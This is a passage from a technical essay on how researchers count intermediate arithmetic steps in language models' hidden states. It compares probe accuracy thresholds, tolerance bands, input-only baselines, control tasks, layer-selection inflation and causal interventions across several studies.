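For results around 40, which are common in school arithmetic, a model with only a good estimate would nearly always pass either rule. Real lists are less orderly and include words and numbers such as 300, so the table probably overstates the effect. The random solutions don't rule out this effect, however, because most numbers from another problem wouldn't be close to the right ones either.

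A second test by Dilgren and Wiegreffe does provide evidence of exact results. They took only the top integer at each latent thought and looked for a calculation that would produce it. They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the top integer changed to the new correct result. They ran the test on 460 problems in which every number was a single token and no number occurred twice.

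For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, a full solution could be verified for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three changes per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. An estimate that was off by several units would seldom pass all three at every step. The verified share was up to 49 percentage points lower for the Llama version, so this evidence doesn't apply equally to all the models. The test misses rough or partial results even when the model uses them, as well as exact results that are only second in the list.

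### How 51% becomes absent

Studies that use trained probes usually report accuracy over a test set. Kudo and colleagues set a threshold of 90% accuracy for counting a result as present. In a problem such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, the sub-answer is B = 5. Merin reports that Kudo and colleagues' probe accuracies were about 51% for the sub-answer and 18% for the final answer before the written reasoning begins, and 95% to 100% during it. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models have not derived an answer by the time they finish reading the problem.

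If the ten digits are equally likely, guessing gives 10%, so 51% is far above chance. Two quite different kinds of hidden state could produce it:

- The state might narrow every sub-answer down to two digits, and the probe would pick the right one half of the time. That would provide 2.3 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit.
- The state might contain the exact digit in about 46% of problems and nothing about it in the others. Lucky guesses would bring the accuracy to 51%.

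With a 90% threshold, the sub-answer is classified as absent in both cases. Counting problem by problem would find no steps that an observer could be sure of in the first case, even though the states contain 70% of the information, and about 46 steps out of 100 in the second.

The accuracy also doesn't show how far off the other 49% of readouts were. If nearly all of them were off by one, counting errors of up to 1 as correct would raise the accuracy above the threshold. But a probe that always output 5 would then be counted correct 30% of the time, so the same threshold would be easier to reach.

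The bar suits the question that Kudo and colleagues asked, which was when a model settles on an answer. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the bar alone, because they also ran causal interventions on the written reasoning. The hidden states may still contain information about the sub-answer before the bar is met. But 51% doesn't establish that the model has begun to calculate it, a possibility that Merin later tested with nearly identical prompts.

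*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) trains a small probe for each step and layer, and takes high accuracy to mean that the model has calculated that step by that layer. It sets no numerical bar, so two readers could disagree about whether an accuracy of 60% shows that the step is present. Like the 90% bar, this criterion can miss a rough size or a residue, because the probe has to predict the result itself.

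### Scoring the first digit of a step

An accuracy of 80% to 90% can also refer to recovering only one digit of a number. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B word problems that needed only addition. The model wrote each step as an equation, and the researchers probed its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. Their best probes recovered the first digit of the correct result in 80% to 90% of steps.

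The first digit was a natural choice because Gemma writes one digit per token. It also suited the study's aim of catching errors, since nearly all of the 3,329 wrong answers in a separate run of about 320,000 three-digit additions had the wrong hundreds digit. But it is a weak criterion for deciding that a complete result is present, because a readout of 3 is correct for every sum from 300 to 399.

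A rough size alone would give a similar accuracy. For three-digit sums spread evenly from 200 to 999, a size probe with a median error of 2.3% would get the first digit right about 84% of the time, but the exact sum only about 2% of the time. Scoring the first digit therefore counts most good estimates as evidence of the step, but it misses a state that contains only the last digit.

Sun and colleagues chose a sample with about as many wrong steps as right ones, which makes the correct digit harder to predict than in a typical sample. Their probes read the digit the model was about to write with up to 92% accuracy. With a 90% accuracy threshold, only the model's own first digit, not the correct one, would count as present in the hidden states. They set no such threshold and used both readouts to predict errors.

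The type of probe and the form of the text also affected the result. A linear probe that predicted the digit as a plain quantity did badly at every layer. When the model wrote its reasoning freely, the best accuracy for the correct digit fell to 69%. These probes were trained on plain addition problems, so the change of setting, rather than missing information, may explain part of the drop.

### When only late steps are readable

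Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on chains of calculations in which every result depends on the one before. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new number from 1 to 49, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

new result = (old result × new number + 1) mod 50

Their linear probes chose among all 50 possible results, so chance accuracy was about 2%. The researchers kept only correctly answered problems and set no fixed accuracy threshold. With two calculations after the starting number, the probes read the single intermediate result almost perfectly at each of the six latent thoughts. With three calculations, both intermediate results usually became readable. With four or more, usually only the last one or two intermediate results did.

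A step count would treat most of a long solution as missing, but the model might not need the earlier results in full. If the new number is 10, for example, old results of 12 and 37 both lead to 21, because only the remainder modulo 5 matters and both leave 2. If a hidden state kept only this remainder, ten candidates would be left, so an exact probe would score about 10% and the step would look absent.

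This is common in the task, because 29 of the 49 possible multipliers share a factor with 50, and each of these makes several old results lead to the same new one. Liang and Pan use this loss of information to explain why the models don't need most of the early history. When they replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, so that no multiplier lost information, the models' accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

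Probes for remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 25 could test whether the results of the early steps are partly preserved. The 50-way probe can't distinguish a useful remainder from a weak trace of the whole number. Tolerance bands would help little, because a small error in an early result can become a large one after multiplying and taking the remainder after division by 50.

### Counting by intervention

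The numbers in a model's latent thoughts may have little effect on its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced every latent thought with the average for its position, which removes whatever is specific to the problem. Accuracy fell by 25 to 31.5 percentage points in three of their models, but by only 5.8 points in the Llama version of Coconut, which had solved 35.7% of the problems. Yet the backward search had found a reference solution for about two-thirds of that model's correct answers.

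The effect of a swap also depends on which latent thought is swapped. In Liang and Pan's shortest problems, swapping the first latent thought with that of another problem produced the other problem's answer 80.1% of the time. Swapping the fifth did so 0.5% of the time, although a probe could still decode the intermediate result there.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested for a step by setting one latent thought to zero and checking whether the model's answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed their answers in about 10% to 20% of problems, or more, depending on which latent thought was removed. The test doesn't look for a particular number, so it can detect a rough size or a single digit if the answer depends on it, but it can't identify which part of which result was lost. It can also miss a result that the model stores in two places.

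Mehrafarin and colleagues instead test whether copying one hidden state from a run with written reasoning into a direct-answer run produces the correct final answer. For 99.5% of problems, at least one copied state led Llama 3.1 8B to the exact answer. Without copying, its accuracy was 8.7%.

The method behind that figure allows many attempts. They tried every token of the written solution at about half of the model's layers, or about 2,400 copies for a 150-token solution in a 32-layer model. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those copies still led to the right answer.

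The model also sometimes wrote out its reasoning after the copy. States from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, and states from the results of calculations only 19.2%. Many copies may therefore have prompted the model to start reasoning in words without supplying any intermediate number. A problem can pass under this rule even if the copied state contains no part of any result, and passing doesn't show which steps were present.

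### The same hidden states under several tolerances

None of these studies scored the same hidden states under several numeric tolerances. Dilgren and Wiegreffe came closest by varying the accepted solutions and operands, but they kept the same rule for matching numbers. It is unknown how much their counts would rise with a 5% or 20% tolerance.

Their projected lists would be enough to test this without training new models. The search for random solutions would have to be repeated at each band width, because a wider band also makes chance matches more likely. For example, a projected 40 matches only 40 under exact scoring, but every whole-number result from 34 to 50 under a 20% band.

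School arithmetic is a poor test for narrow bands, because a 5% band around a whole number below 20 contains no other whole number. GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, would separate the rules better. But the CODI models solved only 9.9% and 12.8% of its problems, so a test restricted to correct answers would have few cases left. Many of the larger numbers would also take more than one token.

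## Partial credit that needs no calculation

A probe that always outputs "four digits" gives the right digit count for about 82% of products of two two-digit numbers. Under the order-of-magnitude rule, it would get credit for finding most of those steps without using the hidden state. The table shows the best fixed answer under each rule for all 8,100 such products.

| Scoring rule | Best fixed answer | Share right |
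|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1,440 (tied with others) | 0.2% |
| 5% band | about 3,700 | about 5% |
| Leading digit | 1 | 24% |
| Last digit | 0 | 27% |
| Magnitude bucket | four digits | 82% |
| Half a decade | about 2,600 | 85% |
| Sign | positive | 100% |

Knowing something about the inputs raises these scores further. For example, the sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 lies between the larger number and twice that number, so a predictor given only the larger one can multiply it by 1.5 and always land within half a decade. Multiplying by 1.6 instead gives an answer within 20% of the sum about two-thirds of the time. However, no predictor given only the larger number can get the exact sum right more than 0.2% of the time.

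Knowing the last digit of only one factor doesn't help on average in guessing the last digit of a product, because 0 is still the best guess and is still right 27% of the time. A multilayer probe with copies of both factors' last digits can look up the answer.

A linear probe can find the size of a product by adding the logarithms of copied factors, even though it can't learn the table of digit products. For 23 and 17, the logarithms give 1.362 + 1.230 = 2.592, which corresponds to 391. It can also find the value of a sum by adding two copied values. The last digit of a sum is harder to get because its position on a circle depends on products of the inputs' sines and cosines, which a linear probe can't compute from separate copies. A linear readout of a product's size, however accurate, is therefore weaker evidence of calculation than a linear readout of a sum's last digit.

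### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

Copies of the inputs reach the position where the answer begins. Merin showed this for Qwen2.5-7B using sets of ten prompts that differ in a single token, which Merin calls minimal pairs. Across 137 such sets, a probe recovered the changed digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and 92% to 97% of the time in a fourth, Ouro-1.4B.

Ordinary probes did much worse than the probe on minimal pairs, even with far more data. After about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe recovered the digit 52% of the time, and only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. At that model's other layers, no ordinary probe got above 29%. The probe on minimal pairs reached 86% on questions from the same test set.

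The minimal-pair probe needs other versions of the test question, so it can show that the digit is present but can't read it from a new prompt. Ordinary probes also do well when the wording stays fixed, as in bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where they read the last digits of both numbers 96% to 100% of the time. In varied word problems, changing one digit moves the hidden state much less than differences between questions move it along the same directions.

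A tolerance band would not have helped the minimal-pair probe in Ouro-1.4B, whose wrong readouts were off by 3.8 on average, compared with 3.7 for random guesses. The hidden state seems to record which digit was there, but not that 7 is closer to 8 than to 2.

So neither a failed nor a successful ordinary probe settles whether the model calculated a number.

### Testing for more than copies

Merin's input-only baseline, the copy ceiling, turns each input digit into a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in that digit's position and 0s elsewhere. A linear probe on these lists can represent any function of the first digit plus any function of the second. If the same kind of probe does better on the hidden state, the state must contain something that depends on the two digits jointly.

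General mixing of the inputs could still produce such a joint dependence. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that language models often have a readable direction for the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of the features is true. The parity of a sum is an exclusive-or, since a + b is odd when exactly one of a and b is odd. So if the parity of an unwritten sum is readable, general mixing may be the reason.

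A linear probe can recover a network's inputs even when the network is untrained. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two coordinates through fixed random waves and then through an untrained network. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. The experiments used simulations and vision models, so they don't show how much information about a sum a probe could recover from a language model's random mixing.

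Merin's operation test checks whether the hidden state follows whichever of a + b or a − b the problem requires. It uses remainders modulo 5 because a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd, so a last-digit probe for one would get partial credit from the other.

For each type of problem, the researcher removes the copies of the inputs and measures how much of the remaining variance each candidate explains:

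D₊ = share of a + b minus share of a − b, on addition problems

D₋ = share of a − b minus share of a + b, on subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

Averaging D₊ and D₋ cancels any fixed bias. For example, a state with a constant bias of 0.003 towards differences has D₊ = −0.003 and D₋ = 0.003, so their average, I, is 0. To pass, both D values must be positive, and I must be clearly above zero and at least 0.30 times N, the average share explained by the needed result.

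Merin based the threshold on artificial hidden states that contained copies and a generic mixture of the inputs but no calculated result. The highest ratio of I to N in 420 sets of these states was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to set the threshold. None of another 420 sets passed.

An earlier version compared probe accuracies and failed on a known case. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate result, probes could decode a + b, a − b and even random functions of the two inputs almost perfectly, so the needed function could be identified from the shares of variance but not from probe accuracy.

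The last test checks whether the model uses the result. It replaces the directions that encode the candidate with those from another problem, after removing any overlap with the directions for copied digits. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the output as predicted in 61% of pairs when the model was about to write the result, and in 81% when it needed a written result four tokens later. For the unwritten country in the city-to-capital prompts, the figure was 79% at the city's token and 0% at the end of the prompt, where the country was readable but the model didn't use it.

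In small networks trained from scratch, the operation test also passed at positions where the model did not use the result. A pass is therefore evidence that the result is present at a position, but only the intervention tests whether the model uses it.

### An unwritten sum in a looped model

Ouro-1.4B passes its hidden states through the same layers up to four times. Some people hope that the extra passes in such models act as hidden reasoning. Merin gave Ouro problems such as one where Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The answer is a + b − c, and the model never writes a + b.

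Just before the last digit of the answer, the sum passed the operation test, but the candidates explained very little of the variance. On addition problems, a + b explained 0.006 of the remaining variance and a − b explained 0.004. On subtraction problems, the shares were 0.001 and 0.008. From these rounded figures, I is 0.0045 and N is 0.007, a ratio of about 0.64. After also removing the effects of the carry and borrow, the ratio was 0.57, still above the threshold of 0.25 set for this task. The needed candidate explains less than 1% of the variance here, compared with 11% to 15% where a model is about to write a result.

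Merin describes this as the intermediate result's sign following the operation. "Sign" here means the plus or minus in a + b and a − b, not whether the result is negative, and the test provides no evidence about how a model represents a number such as −4.

A state that contains the answer and a copy of c could also produce the same signal, since a + b equals the answer plus c. The operation test was inconclusive both before the answer began and at the end of the sentence that gives b, where a running total could have appeared.

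The interventions did not settle whether the model used the sum. Replacing the directions for a + b changed the digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. The evidence is only a faint trace of the sum's remainder modulo 5, and its role in the answer is unknown. Someone counting the model's steps should therefore not count it as finding 60 in Maya's problem.

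### Kudo's early sub-answers

Merin repeated Kudo and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B with problems such as a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 1. Before the model began reasoning, the same kind of probe read b correctly 64% of the time, compared with 51% in the original test, and the model combined the inputs beyond the copy ceiling. The operation test was inconclusive because the state favoured the difference of the inputs even when the problem asked for their sum.

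With a short form of written reasoning, replacing b's directions changed the model's written b in 30% of pairs. That result alone would have suggested that the model used an early sub-answer, but b's directions overlapped with the copied digit's. After Merin removed the overlap, the figure fell to 2%. Replacing only the copied digit's directions changed b in 96% of pairs.

Kudo and colleagues' 90% threshold missed a number that was certainly present. At the last prompt token, the ordinary probe correctly decoded one of the two digits in b's equation only 59% of the time, while a minimal-pair probe decoded it every time.

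The clearest result came from problems the model answered directly. Merin paired problems with the same answer but different values of b, such as 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. If later positions carried b separately, moving the second problem's states into the first should make the model answer 4 (1 + 3), which is wrong for both problems. Replacing the states at all five positions between b's equation and the token before the answer, at every layer, produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the token of the input digit that differed produced it in 88% to 90%.

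When the answers differed, replacing the five positions produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, so those positions may weakly encode the final answer. The direct-answer results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the model doesn't work out b in advance and store it. With written reasoning, the tests can't show whether the model has b before it starts writing.

### Control tasks and input-only baselines

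*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the random-label control that Barez and colleagues recommend. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They call the gap in accuracy between real and random labels selectivity.

On hidden states from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real labels by 0.1 points.

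A control task for last digits of products could use a random multiplication table in which, for example, 3 and 7 always give 8. If a probe learns this table as well as the real one, its accuracy on real products is no evidence that the model multiplied. The same digit pairs have to appear in training and testing, because a probe can't predict a random entry it wasn't trained on.

High control accuracy doesn't always mean that the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the hidden state. One probe in the paper scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it could learn little. Merin's failed test shows the same problem with numbers. Its random functions were almost perfectly readable in a state from which the model was about to write the correct result.

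Control labels can also account for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from written reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into a direct-answer run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. A control for step number could likewise shuffle results only among those at the same step, because later results in a solution may tend to be larger.

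For a step count, the baseline in the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues should be the numbers in the problem:

credit = score(inputs and hidden state) − score(inputs alone)

Both scores must use the same scoring rule, test problems and type of probe. If the rule accepts answers within 5%, the input-only predictor must be trained to land within 5%, and if it checks only the last digit, the predictor must be trained on last digits. Subtracting only the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for a digit and 50% for a sign, would often give far too much credit.

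If the input-only predictor is right 82% of the time and adding the hidden state raises this to 90%, the hidden state adds 8 of a possible 18 percentage points. Reporting only that 90 of 100 steps were found would not show this. But the calculation doesn't identify which eight steps the hidden state supplied, so a count for a single problem needs a probe that outputs probabilities.

For errors measured on a continuous scale, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, uses the proportion of error removed:

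error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

Its control probe is trained on randomly shuffled targets. A size probe would almost always beat that control, even if it only added the logarithms of copied inputs. If the denominator were the input-only predictor's error instead, a probe that did no better than adding those logarithms would score 0.

With this baseline, when a linear probe can calculate the size of a product from the inputs, decoding that size from the hidden state doesn't show that the model multiplied, even if it did. The result is then inconclusive, and the researcher needs another kind of readout or an intervention.

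### Looking in many places

If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, 20 independent guesses include at least one right answer with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If a researcher checks 20 hidden states for the last digit of each result and credits a step when any of them matches, 4.4 steps of a five-step solution would get credit by chance on average. Exact matches can also occur by chance when the search is large. If there are 1,000 equally likely results, 1,400 independent checks, one for each layer and position in a 50-token prompt to Qwen2.5-7B, would find a given result by chance 75% of the time.

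Neighbouring layers have similar contents, so looks at them are not independent and the true rates are lower than the formula gives. The gap depends on the model and the probes, so a shuffled search is more useful than the formula. Trying several scoring rules adds more looks, especially when a pass under any of them counts.

Choosing one layer for the whole test set inflates the score much less than choosing a new layer for each step. If chance is 10%, the best of 28 uninformative layers would typically score about 12% on 1,000 test problems and about 18% on 50.

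The inflation from choosing a layer on the test data varies widely. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best layer's accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of a layer chosen on other data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain-wave recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed better than the output layer when the researchers chose it on the test data, but worse when they chose it on separate data.

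The remedy is to choose the layer, position, scoring rule and width of the tolerance band on one set of problems and count steps on another. Repeating this with several splits of the data allows every problem to be used for testing without influencing its own score.

The researcher should also shuffle the reference results and run the whole search again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this 200 times per layer for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. Such a probe could fit its training data perfectly even without any real signal. If the real search keeps the best of many layers, each shuffled search should too. Otherwise, the test compares the best real layer with a typical shuffled one.

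For a step count, the shuffled results should be close in size to the real ones, unlike most of the numbers in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's random solutions. Replacing 391 with 388 or 402 from other problems would test whether the search matches only the exact result or any number close to it.

Shuffling the results can't detect every false finding, because the inputs a model copies are related to the real results but not to the shuffled ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a version of the model with random weights. That version still receives the input numbers, so the comparison shows how much of a result a probe can recover without any learned arithmetic. In the paper's example, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

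### What an approximate value should change

A causal intervention can show that a hidden state affects the answer, but the researcher has to work out what answer to expect. This is simple when the values are exact. In an example from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the model is given 4 + 2 + 8, and replacing the intermediate sum, 6, with 11 should change the answer from 14 to 19.

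*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such tests, checks whether the model's output matches the predicted one. The definition in *PLOT* (2026) lets the form of agreement depend on the task, so a test that intervenes on a rough value could accept answers within a tolerance. That tolerance has to account for how later steps change the relative error. A 2% error in 391 is about 8, which changes the answer to 391 − 100 by less than 3% but the answer to 391 − 380 by more than 70%.

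The two problems must also have products far enough apart that the original answer falls outside the band around the predicted one. Suppose an intervention should change the product in 23 × 17 − 100 from 391 to 400, and so the answer from 291 to 300. A model unaffected by the intervention would still write 291, which would count as a success because it is within 5% of 300.

If one direction encodes log size, moving along it makes a sharper prediction. Raising the base-2 logarithm of the product by 1 should double the product, not the final answer. This distinguishes an intervention on the intermediate result from one that only makes the answer larger:

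| Change in log2 | Product changes, then subtract 100 | Only the final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 682 | 582 |
| +0.5 | 453 | 412 |
| −0.5 | 176 | 206 |

Published tests use weaker criteria. Zhu and colleagues counted any larger answer as a success. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tested whether larger changes to a hidden state produced larger answers to factual questions, such as the year someone was born. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation between the size of the change and the answer was 0.84 for birth years and 0.65 for populations.

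A rank correlation depends only on the order of the answers. For the town of Zittau, the model originally gave a population of 40,000, and stronger changes raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The correlation was 0.98, even though no town is that large. Changes along one property's direction also affected other properties. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for unrelated ones, so some of these directions may encode large and small numbers in general.

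If a model combines a rough size with an exact last digit, its answers should move in steps. When the product is 391, raising only its size to 394 should still produce 391, the nearest number ending in 1. Raising the size to 397 should produce 401, and the final answer would then go straight from 291 to 301. Steps of exactly 10 would be better evidence for two separate parts than a smooth rise or an irregular jump. Intervening on the digits should leave the rest unchanged, as the digit swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* largely did.

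A model may use a rough value even if intervening on that value has no effect. The model may also store the same information elsewhere, which may be why Cacioli's log-size direction had little effect in the late layer, or the intervention may be too weak. In Merin's small networks, removing the overlap with the copied inputs sometimes left only 26% to 44% of the result's directions. The test then detected the result in just three of five networks, although all five were known to use it.
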